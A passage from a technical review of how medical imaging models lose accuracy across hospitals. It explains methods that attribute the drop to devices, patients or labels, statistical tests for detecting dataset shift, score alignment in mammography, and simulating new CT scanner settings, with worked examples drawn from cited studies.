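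| Shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 0.96 | 0.80 | Unknown | 0.92 |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

On the shared mix, accuracy is 0.896 with the old hospital's labels and 0.876 with the new hospital's. Accuracy therefore falls by 2.4, 2.0 and 7.6 percentage points over the three steps. DISDE attributes the first and third drops, 10 of the 12 points, to the change in images, mostly to the very hazy ones. But poor camera optics and cataracts both cause haze, so the 10 points could come from the equipment, the patients or both.

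Nobody can list every kind of real image, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell which source each case came from. If the two sets are the same size, each case gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the other source. Cases whose source is obvious therefore get much less weight than cases the classifier can't place. In the example, a clear photograph has a 25% probability of coming from the new hospital and a hazy one has a 50% probability. Those weights turn the old hospital's 75:25 mix of clear and hazy photographs into the shared 60:40 mix.

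The method needs many shared cases, meaning ones that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either dataset. The network that could distinguish Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's more than 99.9% of the time would leave almost none. Cai and colleagues let the analyst replace the full image with a summary, such as a model's learned features or the patient's age. A coarser summary gives more overlap, but the second step then includes every difference that the summary leaves out.

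For example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Education had been deliberately left out of the inputs, and DISDE assigned much of the drop to a changed link between the inputs and employment. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. If an analyst summarised X-rays by the patient's age alone, the effect of a new machine would likewise appear in the second step, even though the labels had not changed.

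DISDE can also show why a method meant to reduce the drop failed. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to give satellite images from different periods similar features. Less of the drop came from differences in the features, as intended, but more came from a change in how features relate to labels, and the network did no better overall on the new images. Harmonising medical images could fail in the same way if it removes signs of disease along with signs of the scanner.

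### Switching one mechanism at a time

A drop can have more than two causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it among any number of them with Shapley values, the averaging rule from game theory. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph and list its *mechanisms*. A mechanism is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. If age affects the image and the image determines the label, the mechanisms are P(age), P(image ∣ age) and P(label ∣ image).
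2. Form every combination in which some mechanisms have switched to the new hospital's version and the rest have not. Three mechanisms give eight combinations.
3. Estimate the model's performance under each combination by giving the old hospital's images new weights.
4. For each mechanism, calculate how much performance changes when it switches, and average the result over all the orders in which the mechanisms could switch.

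The shares add up to the total drop. A mechanism that is the same at both hospitals gets a share of zero, and one that improves performance gets a share with the opposite sign.

The weights in step 3 are *density ratios*, which compare how likely a value is at the new hospital with how likely it is at the old one. Two classifiers that predict the hospital are enough to estimate the ratio for P(image ∣ age). One uses the age and the image, and the other uses only the age. With "odds" meaning the probability of the new hospital divided by the probability of the old one,

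weight = odds from age and image / odds from age alone.

Suppose a 70-year-old patient's X-ray comes from the old hospital. A classifier using only the patient's age gives a 60% probability that the X-ray came from the new hospital, or odds of 1.5. A classifier using both age and image gives 80%, or odds of 4. The weight is 4 / 1.5 = 2.67, so this X-ray counts as 2.67 images when estimating performance if only P(image ∣ age) changed to match the new hospital. If the second classifier gave 99.9% instead, the weight would be 666, and one unusual X-ray could determine the result.

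Every value that can occur at the new hospital must therefore also be possible at the old one. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, point out that the data contain only two of the combinations, the one with no mechanisms switched and the one with all of them switched. The others are counterfactual, and the method estimates them by combining weights with regressions that predict the outcome. The answer is right as long as, for each mechanism, either the weights or the regression is right. The method still needs this overlap between the hospitals, because without it the weights don't exist and the regression has to extrapolate to patients or images absent from its training data.

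The analyst also needs to know the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which exactly the same drop occurs whether X causes Y and P(X) has changed, or Y causes X and P(Y) has changed. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and the data alone generally can't show which graph is right. Choosing between them requires knowing how the labels were produced, such as whether they are outlines drawn from a scan or diagnoses from a biopsy.

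### Shares for the two-hospital example

With only a device and a population to switch, there are two possible orders. The device's share is the average of its effect in the old population and its effect in the new one:

Device share = ½ · [A(new, old) − A(old, old)] + ½ · [A(new, new) − A(old, new)].

The population's share is calculated the same way, with equipment and population swapped. The table divides the 12-point drop from 0.92 to 0.80 this way for each of the three pairs of values that could fill the missing cells.

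| Main cause of the drop | New device, old population | Old device, new population | Device share | Population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.81 | 0.91 | 11 points | 1 point |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1 point | 11 points |
| Interaction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6 points | 6 points |

In the last row, the averaging rule gives half of the 10-point interaction to each cause. An analyst who saw only "6 and 6" might think the device and the population each caused a moderate drop on its own. Reporting 1 point for the device, 1 for the population and 10 for the interaction would avoid this mistake.

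The shares also don't predict how much a repair would achieve. If the new hospital bought the old type of scanner, accuracy there would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, a gain of 11 points, although the device's share is only 6. A hospital deciding whether to replace a scanner needs the effect in its own patients, A(new, new) − A(old, new), rather than an average over two populations.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the American Midwest and tested it in the South. They first removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift in age. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age, and adding older patients to the training data reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. This supports the finding that age contributed to the drop, though its true share was unknown.

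In the two-hospital example, Shapley attribution can't show which row of the table is true. To estimate accuracy for the new device in the old population, it would have to reweight the old hospital's images to resemble images from the new scanner. This is impossible if none of the old hospital's images look like images from that scanner.

### Tumour patches from five Dutch hospitals

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node slides from people with breast cancer. The task is to tell whether the centre of a small image patch contains tumour tissue. They converted the patches into features with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then trained a simple classifier for each of five hospitals and tested each one on the other four. Pathologists had labelled the tissue by looking at it, so the graph runs from image to label and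 has two mechanisms, P(X) and P(Y ∣ X).

The method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to P(X), the distribution of the images, so differences in how pathologists labelled similar tissue were probably not the main cause. But the result doesn't separate equipment from population, because stains, scanners and patients all affect P(X), and the method treats it as a single mechanism with one share of the loss. To divide that share, an analyst would need a record of the anatomy or of the patients' characteristics.

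*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that includes the patch version of Camelyon17, lists patients, staining and image acquisition as possible sources of the differences between hospitals, and cites earlier research suggesting that staining is the main source in similar datasets. If that is also true of Camelyon17, most of the P(X) share would be an acquisition effect, but the evidence for this comes from that earlier research and not from the attribution itself.

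The collection allows a partial check on the scanner's effect. According to *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training in the Generalization* (2025), three of the hospitals had their slides digitised on the same scanner, while each of the other two used a different one. When a classifier is trained at one of those three hospitals and tested at another, the stains and patients change but the scanner does not. If its performance dropped almost as much there as at the other two hospitals, the scanner would probably matter little. The comparison would still be rough, because each of those two hospitals also has its own staining and patients.

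The dataset covers fewer patients than its size suggests. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) describes about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, ten per hospital. Tens of thousands of patches from one hospital therefore show the tissue of at most ten people, and ten people can differ from another ten by chance. Researchers also can't use the patient numbers in Camelyon17 to match real people, because the organisers grouped each hospital's slides into artificial patients (*Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, 2026).

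Researchers often group device and patient differences together. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies and sorts shifts into four categories. It puts differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations in the same category, covariate shift, which is a change in P(X). The survey also warns that common measures such as AUC and the Dice score don't test whether a causal explanation is right.

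### Multiple sclerosis lesions at four centres

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues adapted Shapley attribution to models that outline lesions. They used brain MRI scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves visible patches of damage (lesions) in the brain. The scans came from four centres, and seven annotators had outlined the lesions.

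In the causal graph, the scanner S and the disease D affect the image X, and the image and the annotator A determine the outline Y. Every patient has multiple sclerosis, so D is constant. This leaves an acquisition mechanism, P(X ∣ S), and an annotation mechanism, P(Y ∣ X, A). For each, the team trained a classifier to predict whether a case came from the training or the test environment, and converted its probabilities into density ratios. A classifier can easily memorise the scans of so few patients, so the team penalised abrupt changes in its output and averaged its predictions over altered copies of each scan.

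In one experiment, a model was trained on one annotator's outlines and tested against another's. In the other, a model was trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. The table gives each mechanism's share of the performance change, in percentage points.

| What changed | Measure | Acquisition share | Annotation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
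| Annotator | F1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| Centre | Dice | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |
| Centre | F1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |

On average, the mechanism the researchers meant to change received the larger share of the performance drop. But the spread exceeds the average in nearly every cell, so the ranking is much less certain than it looks from the averages.

The experiment with different annotators also provides a check on the method. Commowick, Istace and colleagues (2018), who assembled the dataset, report in *Objective Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* that all seven experts outlined lesions in all 53 patients. Changing the annotator therefore doesn't change the scans, so the true acquisition share should be zero, apart from chance differences between the training and test patients. The estimates were 1.6 points for Dice and 5.8 for F1, with wide spreads. Gordaliza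 and colleagues suggest that different annotators may have labelled different patients, but this conflicts with Commowick and colleagues' description. Estimation error is a more likely explanation, and an error of that size could account for much of the 6.5-point acquisition share between centres.

The formula for the weights is a possible source of error. Zhang and colleagues divide the odds from a variable and its causes by the odds from the causes alone. Gordaliza and colleagues' printed formula omits this division. If their software follows the printed formula, the annotation weights also reflect differences between the scans, so the two shares aren't fully separated.

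The analysis by Gordaliza and colleagues does not measure how much of the performance drop comes from population differences. They name demographic changes as a possible cause of failure, but their acquisition mechanism depends only on the scanner and the disease. Each centre in the dataset had its own scanner and its own patients, so the analysis counts any difference between the centres' patients as an acquisition difference.

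| Centre | Scanner | Patients | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Rennes | Siemens, 3 tesla | 15 | 44 |
| 3, Bordeaux | General Electric, 3 tesla | 8 | 49 |
| 7, Lyon | Siemens, 1.5 tesla | 15 | 45 |
| 8, Lyon | Philips, 3 tesla | 15 | 46 |

Bordeaux was the test centre, so the share of the drop attributed to acquisition is based on eight people. How much disease those eight had could strongly affect that estimate. Commowick and colleagues ran 13 earlier programs on part of the same dataset and found the worst Dice scores in patients with a small total lesion volume. The squared correlation between lesion volume and a patient's average score was 0.82.

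Dice scores tend to be lower when the total lesion volume is smaller, partly because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a program misses 1 millilitre of lesion and wrongly marks 1 millilitre of healthy tissue. If the scan contains 20 millilitres of lesions, the Dice score is 2 × 19 / (20 + 20) = 0.95. If it contains 2 millilitres, the same mistakes give 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50.

The 13 programs had an average Dice score of 0.38 in Bordeaux and between 0.48 and 0.50 at the other centres. Commowick and colleagues attribute the lower score to the Bordeaux scanner, which was missing from the training data. But if the Bordeaux patients had smaller lesions, the score could have fallen even on a scanner included in the training data. Comparing lesion volumes across the four centres would be a simple first check. The two Lyon scanners belong to the same hospital, so training on one and testing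 on the other would at least avoid a change of hospital.

Gordaliza and colleagues recommend testing attribution on synthetic data where the true shares are known. Zhang and colleagues had tested their own method this way, with good results, on artificial data and on altered pictures of digits and faces. A similar test on brain scans could change the contrast and lesion volume in one set of patients' scans by known amounts, then compare the estimated shares with the true ones.

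### Shares for recorded variables

If a dataset records patient and imaging variables, an analyst can assign each one a share of the performance drop. In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) did this for models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained one model on each of three American collections, from the NIH, Stanford and a Boston hospital, and tested it on the other two. They then resampled the external test set to match the internal one in view, age, sex, other findings or image shape, and averaged the change in AUC from matching each variable over different orders of matching.

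| Trained at | Tested at | Loss of AUC | View | Other findings | Age, sex and image shape | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Stanford | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Stanford | Boston | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
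| Boston | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

Unlike the Camelyon17 analysis, this one gives separate figures for an imaging variable and for patient variables. View mattered only for the model trained at the NIH, probably because that collection has only frontal X-rays, while the other two also include side views. This acquisition effect comes from the choice of view rather than the make of machine. It may also include some effect of illness, since very sick patients are more likely to have portable X-rays.

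On average, the recorded variables explained only 27% of the loss. The unexplained part includes the effects of exposure settings and race, because the three collections had no common record of them. It also includes differences in labelling, because each collection had its own procedure for assigning diagnoses. Wu and colleagues also matched the variables one after another instead of jointly, so two test sets could have the same overall mix of ages and views even if older patients had portable X-rays more often in one than in the other.

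Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, developed a two-level method. It divides the recorded variables into baseline characteristics W, such as age and sex, and other variables Z, such as diagnoses. The upper level splits the drop into three terms, for changes in P(W), P(Z ∣ W) and P(Y ∣ W, Z). The lower level estimates how important each variable in Z is to the second and third terms, with confidence intervals. These importance scores measure how well a change in one variable explains why performance fell more for some types of patient than for others, so they are not percentage points of accuracy.

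The main example uses hospital records rather than images. A model trained to predict readmission in general patients was 70% accurate for them but 53% accurate for people with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the input variables, and two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health had the highest scores. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

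Feng and colleagues say that images would first have to be reduced to a small set of features or recognisable concepts, and that direct analysis of images needs more research. Reducing the image to a foundation model's features would not solve the present problem, because those features mix traces of the scanner with traces of the patient. A more useful choice would be to put patients' characteristics in W and the device, view and settings in Z. The three terms would then be:

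- **Population:** the hospitals have different patients.
- **Acquisition:** the hospitals image similar patients differently.
- **Everything else:** unrecorded differences in patients, processing or labels.

If the new hospital has more older patients, and older patients get portable X-rays more often at both hospitals, the resulting drop in performance would count as a population effect. This corresponds to the total effect of age.

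Such an analysis would require each hospital to record the same patient and imaging variables for every X-ray. It would also require overlap, meaning that every combination of patient type and device at the new hospital also occurs at the old one. If the new hospital uses a make of scanner that the old one lacked, the acquisition term is undefined. Feng and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to combinations that occur at both hospitals, as DISDE does, but this would exclude all X-rays from the unfamiliar scanner.

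An average share can also hide serious harm to a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another, but much worse for one group of patients. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen limit in any group above a chosen size. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the loss. These yes-or-no tests need less data than precise estimates of every share. They could help find an interaction, such as a scanner that reduces accuracy only for people with small tumours, provided the hospitals recorded tumour size.

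## Recognising the kind of shift without diagnostic labels

Attribution methods divide a measured drop in accuracy among its possible causes, so they need diagnoses for the new images. A hospital that has just started using a model often has none, because biopsy results can take weeks and labelling every new batch is expensive. It can still compare the new images and the model's scores for them with a *reference set*, a labelled sample that represents the data on which the developers validated the model. Without new labels, this comparison can't measure accuracy or reveal annotation shift.

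The comparison has to use groups of images rather than single ones. Suppose a clinic starts to see mostly one kind of patient who was also present in the reference set. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* that no individual image is then unusual, so software that looks for unusual images will miss the change.

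### Comparing the model's scores

The simplest test compares the model's scores on the reference set with its scores on the new images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, introduced it as a general method for machine learning. Let F(s) be the share of images with a score of s or lower. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|, over all scores s.

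With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, a gap of about 0.07 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 new images, the gap must reach about 0.14. A model with several outputs needs one test per output, and the analyst divides the 5% by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*) to limit false alarms.

Some shifts barely affect the scores. If only the mix of two groups of patients changes, then

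D = change in one group's share × D between the two groups' scores.

Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 4% to 20%, and the largest gap between the score distributions of sick and healthy patients is 0.6. The test then measures a gap of 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096, which 500 images are enough to detect. Suppose instead that the share of women falls from 51% to 25%. A pneumonia model gives men and women similar scores, so the largest gap between their distributions might be 0.05. The test then measures a gap of 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.013, which is far too small to detect with 500 images.

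### Comparing image features

The second test compares the images themselves. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, z, and a *kernel* measures how similar two images' features are:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ).

The kernel is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale and is usually the median distance between images. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares similarity within each set to similarity between the sets:

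MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets.

If both sets come from the same distribution, MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.50 within each set but 0.46 between them, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.08. To test whether chance could produce that value, the analyst pools the images, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

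Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared the two tests on shifts they created by resampling public datasets. The score test detected less than 5% of changes in the sex mix of chest X-rays. Its results for prevalence were much better. Roschewitz and colleagues gave these detection rates for PadChest, the Spanish X-ray collection, with 1,000 new images:

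| Test | Prevalence shift | Change in sex mix | Change in scanner mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Using both tests together detected nearly all the shifts.

The feature test depends heavily on which network supplies the features. The diagnostic model's features were poor at revealing changes in sex mix, probably because training had focused them on signs of disease. *Self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels, keep more information unrelated to disease. With their features, the test detected 85% of sex-mix changes from 250 images and all from 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on ordinary photographs did as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

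Other studies needed far more images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Even with 4,000 images in each set, they detected a change in the sex mix only when the increase in men reached 40%. Their score test was also nearly as sensitive as their combined test. They took their features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, which may explain much of the difference.

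Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested a third approach on retinal photographs. They trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than chance. This was the only one of their three tests to detect changes in the ratio of male to female patients, but detecting 79% of those changes took 30,000 training images, which a small clinic might need years to collect.

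An alarm from either test shows that something has changed, but it does not show that the model has become less accurate. In Kore and colleagues' data, the combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 while the model's average AUC stayed stable. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered a chest X-ray model's features only in directions that its final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The feature test raised an alarm all six times and the score test never did. When they altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score test in 52%.

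However, the score test is not always better at predicting how much a model's performance will drop. In the same study, the change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much worse the probabilities became, but a feature measure better predicted the loss of AUC.

### Separating prevalence shift from other changes

Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two tests into a procedure that distinguishes between prevalence shift, *covariate shift* (a change in the images from any other cause) and a mixture of both.

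1. **Detect.** Run the score test and the feature test. If neither finds a significant difference after the Bonferroni correction, conclude that there is no shift.
2. **Estimate the new prevalence.** Use the model's scores on the new images, without diagnoses.
3. **Resample the reference set.** Draw sick and healthy patients from it so that its prevalence matches the estimate.
4. **Compare the features again.** If the difference is no longer significant, prevalence shift alone explains it. If it remains, covariate shift is present.
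5. **Compare the scores again.** If covariate shift is present and resampling removed a significant difference in scores, conclude that the shift is mixed. Otherwise, conclude that it is covariate shift alone.

The second step works because a model with known error rates flags more people when disease is more common. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and it flags 26% of new patients. Then

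prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%.

Roschewitz and colleagues use a method that draws on the full scores. Let p(i ∣ x) be the model's probability of class i for image x, and let wᵢ be the new prevalence of that class divided by the old one. The method searches for the values of w that make this true for every class:

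average over new images of p(i ∣ x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j ∣ x) = old prevalence of class i.

The division undoes the change in prevalence, so the right w recovers the old class proportions from the new images. Both calculations assume that sick patients' images look the same as before, that healthy patients' images do too, and that the classes mean the same thing in both places. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports that such estimates failed to reveal that one class was missing from the other collection's labelling scheme.

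Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on two chest X-ray collections, the EMBED mammograms, and a set of retinal photographs. They drew each shifted sample 200 times and counted how often the procedure gave the right answer.

| Shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (250 four-image exams for mammography) | 89% |
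| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

When there was no shift, the detection step raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, and slightly more often for mammograms. The revised version that Roschewitz and colleagues published in 2025 leaves out one of the X-ray collections. With 500 images, its averages are 91% for prevalence shift, 87% for covariate shift and 75% for mixed shifts.

The 89% for acquisition shift is how often the procedure called these shifts "covariate", which is also the correct answer for a change in sex mix. Roschewitz and colleagues state that the method can't tell population shift from acquisition shift. Both change the distribution of the images, and in the diagram from *Causality matters in medical imaging* they can be distinguished only by the anatomy, which isn't observed.

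Some of the acquisition shifts also involved different patients. The retinal set, RETINA (unrelated to the RETINA Benchmark), combines photographs from the United States, India and France. Roschewitz and colleagues created an "acquisition" shift by changing the share from each source, which changes the cameras and the patients together, as in the benchmark's Country Shift task. The procedure identified these shifts perfectly with only 250 images, perhaps because so much changed at once, and this result raises the average. The shifts in PadChest and EMBED are closer to pure equipment changes because each collection comes from one institution. Even there, patients can differ between machines, as the threefold difference in pneumonia rates between PadChest's two makes of machine suggests.

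The last step can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a new scanner alters the images and raises healthy patients' scores. The estimated prevalence will be too high, and if the resampled reference set matches the inflated scores, the procedure will classify the shift as mixed even though disease has not become more common. The procedure can also miss a real rise in prevalence. If disease has become more common but the scanner also distorts the scores, resampling may fail to remove the difference, and the procedure will then classify the shift as covariate shift alone.

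A reviewer of the 2025 version raised a similar objection, that changes in scores could come from poor generalisation rather than a change in prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that scores alone are not enough, so the procedure also uses features. The features help detect that the images have changed, but they don't correct a prevalence estimate that the new scanner has distorted.

### What device and patient records add

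Hospitals store most scans in DICOM, a format that can record the machine, its settings and the patient's age and sex alongside the image. *CheXstray* (2022) describes a monitoring system for chest X-rays that tracks this information together with image features and model scores. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes its successor, which uses the same three sources but a more capable network to extract the image features.

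Records of scanner changes and patient demographics can narrow down the cause of a covariate shift. Suppose the feature test raises an alarm in the month when a hospital installs a second scanner, but the mix of patients' ages and sexes stays the same. The scanner is then the more likely cause. The hospital can check by testing only the latest images from its old scanner. If those have changed too, the new scanner can't be the whole explanation. If they haven't, a general change in the hospital's patients is unlikely, though staff may be sending different patients to the new scanner.

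Scanner and patient records can't separate equipment differences from population differences when both arise together, for example if a hospital replaces its only scanner in the same month that it opens a clinic for older patients. The records may also omit cataracts, disease severity or an update to the scanner's image processing. They can show a change in disease prevalence only if they include diagnoses.

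*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial monitoring two commercial programs that read chest X-rays. At one site, the researchers searched 898 images for unusual features. Of the 66 outliers with listed causes, 43 had poor positioning, 16 showed an implant or medical device and 12 had an image artefact, with some images in more than one category. An implant is a difference in the patient and an artefact usually comes from the imaging, but poor positioning, the most common cause, could come from either, like the bad framing in the São Paulo photographs.

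Luis and colleagues also tracked how often each program reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. One program began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected. The cause could be more patients with such masses, a change in imaging, or chance, because the team ran many such checks. They note that adjusting for age and sex may not account for all the differences between patients.

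### Score alignment in mammography

The cause matters because a correction for one kind of shift can do harm if the shift is of another kind. An example is *score alignment*, which Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. It maps scores from a new device onto the distribution of scores from the old one:

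aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)).

If 95% of scores on the new scanner are below 0.62, and 95% of scores on the old one were below 0.50, a score of 0.62 on the new scanner is converted to 0.50. The AUC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags the same share of people as it did on the old scanner. The method needs no diagnoses, and about 250 women's exams from the new scanner were enough.

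The 2023 study trained a breast cancer model and set its threshold using mammograms from a Hologic machine in Britain. It then tested the model on mammograms from three other makes of machine, measuring performance with the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Machine | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
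| Siemens | Britain | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | Britain | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment more than doubled the index for the Giotto machine. It hardly changed the index for the other two machines but restored their intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. The Giotto machine was the only one outside Britain, so the study can't show that the equipment alone caused the large error. Another test better separated equipment from population. The team took images of patients in the same British dataset, made on the original machine, and sharpened them to imitate a software update. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, and alignment restored it.

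Alignment assumes that prevalence is about the same on both devices. Suppose a model screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and flags 5% of all the women screened. The share flagged then rises to 10%. Either a new device has raised everyone's scores, or the clinic has started accepting women referred for a lump, so 760 of every 10,000 now have cancer. The table assumes that scores follow typical bell-shaped distributions.

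| Situation | Women with cancer | Women flagged | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| New device, no alignment | 100 | 1,000 | 89 | 11 |
| New device, with alignment | 100 | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| More cancer, no alignment | 760 | 1,000 | 608 | 152 |
| More cancer, with alignment | 760 | 500 | About 430 | About 330 |

If the device caused the rise, alignment restores the original threshold and spares about 490 healthy women a false alarm, but misses the nine extra cancers that the looser threshold found. If cancer has become more common, alignment more than doubles the number of missed cancers. It also returns the share of women flagged to its usual level, so anyone who monitors only that figure won't notice the problem.

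The opposite mistake is to correct for prevalence when the device is responsible. In this example, the formula for estimating prevalence gives 7.6% in both situations, because the same share of women is flagged in each. A correction based on that estimate would multiply every woman's predicted odds of cancer by about eight, even if cancer were no more common than before.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes another use of alignment, as a test for prevalence shift. The analyst measures how much alignment changes the scores, and no change means no shift. But alignment was designed to correct for device effects, so a new device can also produce a change, and this test can't identify the cause either.

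The 2023 study advises against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggests waiting a few days so that staff can investigate. In the example, about 9% of the flagged women have cancer if the device caused the rise, compared with 61% if cancer has become more common. Follow-up results for 20 randomly chosen flagged women would usually be enough to tell the two situations apart.

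## Simulating a different device on existing images

If a hospital has no images of its own patients from a new device, researchers can try to simulate them. They use an algorithm to alter each image from the old device so that it looks as if it came from the new one, then test the model on the altered images. The patients and their diagnoses stay the same, so the result estimates A(new, old), the model's unmeasured accuracy on the new device in the old population. The estimate is right only if the algorithm makes the changes the new device would make, without changing the anatomy or disease shown.

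### Rebuilding a CT image from its raw data

A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body from many angles. Software calculates the image from these measurements (the *projections*) using a filter called a *kernel*. A soft kernel gives a smooth image, while a sharp one shows edges more clearly but adds noise. Repeating the calculation with another kernel gives the image the scanner would have produced with that setting, so the two images are a real pair that differ only in the kernel.

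*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs from 300 people screened for lung cancer in Tianjin. A commercial program looked for the nodule that determines a person's follow-up, which is the non-calcified nodule with the largest solid part. Two radiologists had found such a nodule in 111 of the 300 people.

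| | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Program reported such a nodule in the scan | 86 of 111 | 35 of 111 |
| Program detected the radiologists' nodule | 97 of 111 | 91 of 111 |
| Program agreed on its type | 50 of 57 | 11 of 62 |

Sensitivity fell from 77.5% to 31.5%, although the program still detected most nodules. It mainly got their type wrong, for example by calling a solid nodule calcified, which excluded it. The last row covers only nodules that the program also ranked as the largest. The radiologists had searched for nodules on medium-soft images, which may favour that kernel slightly, but differences between patients can't explain the result.

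Researchers can also simulate a lower radiation dose by adding noise to the projections. If a detector counts N photons on average, chance variation is about √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the relative noise, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies it by 3.2. Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, combined three doses with three kernels to make nine versions of each of 100 chest scans. Measurements of brightness agreed closely across the versions (average concordance 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but measurements of texture did not (0.50). An earlier study, *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible at Different CT Acquisition* (2019), made 320 versions of each of 23 scans by varying dose, kernel and slice thickness.

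This method can't simulate another manufacturer's scanner, because the projections still come from the original X-ray tube and detector. It also requires the raw data, which hospitals usually delete soon after the scan.

### Changing the finished image by known amounts

Without raw data, researchers can blur the finished image, add noise or change its contrast. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) uses blur to represent differences in optical sharpness between CT scanners, random noise to represent differences in their detectors, and shrinking and re-enlarging the image to represent lower resolution. It represents a different brightness curve with *gamma correction*, which raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power. A power of 1.7, for example, changes a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.31.

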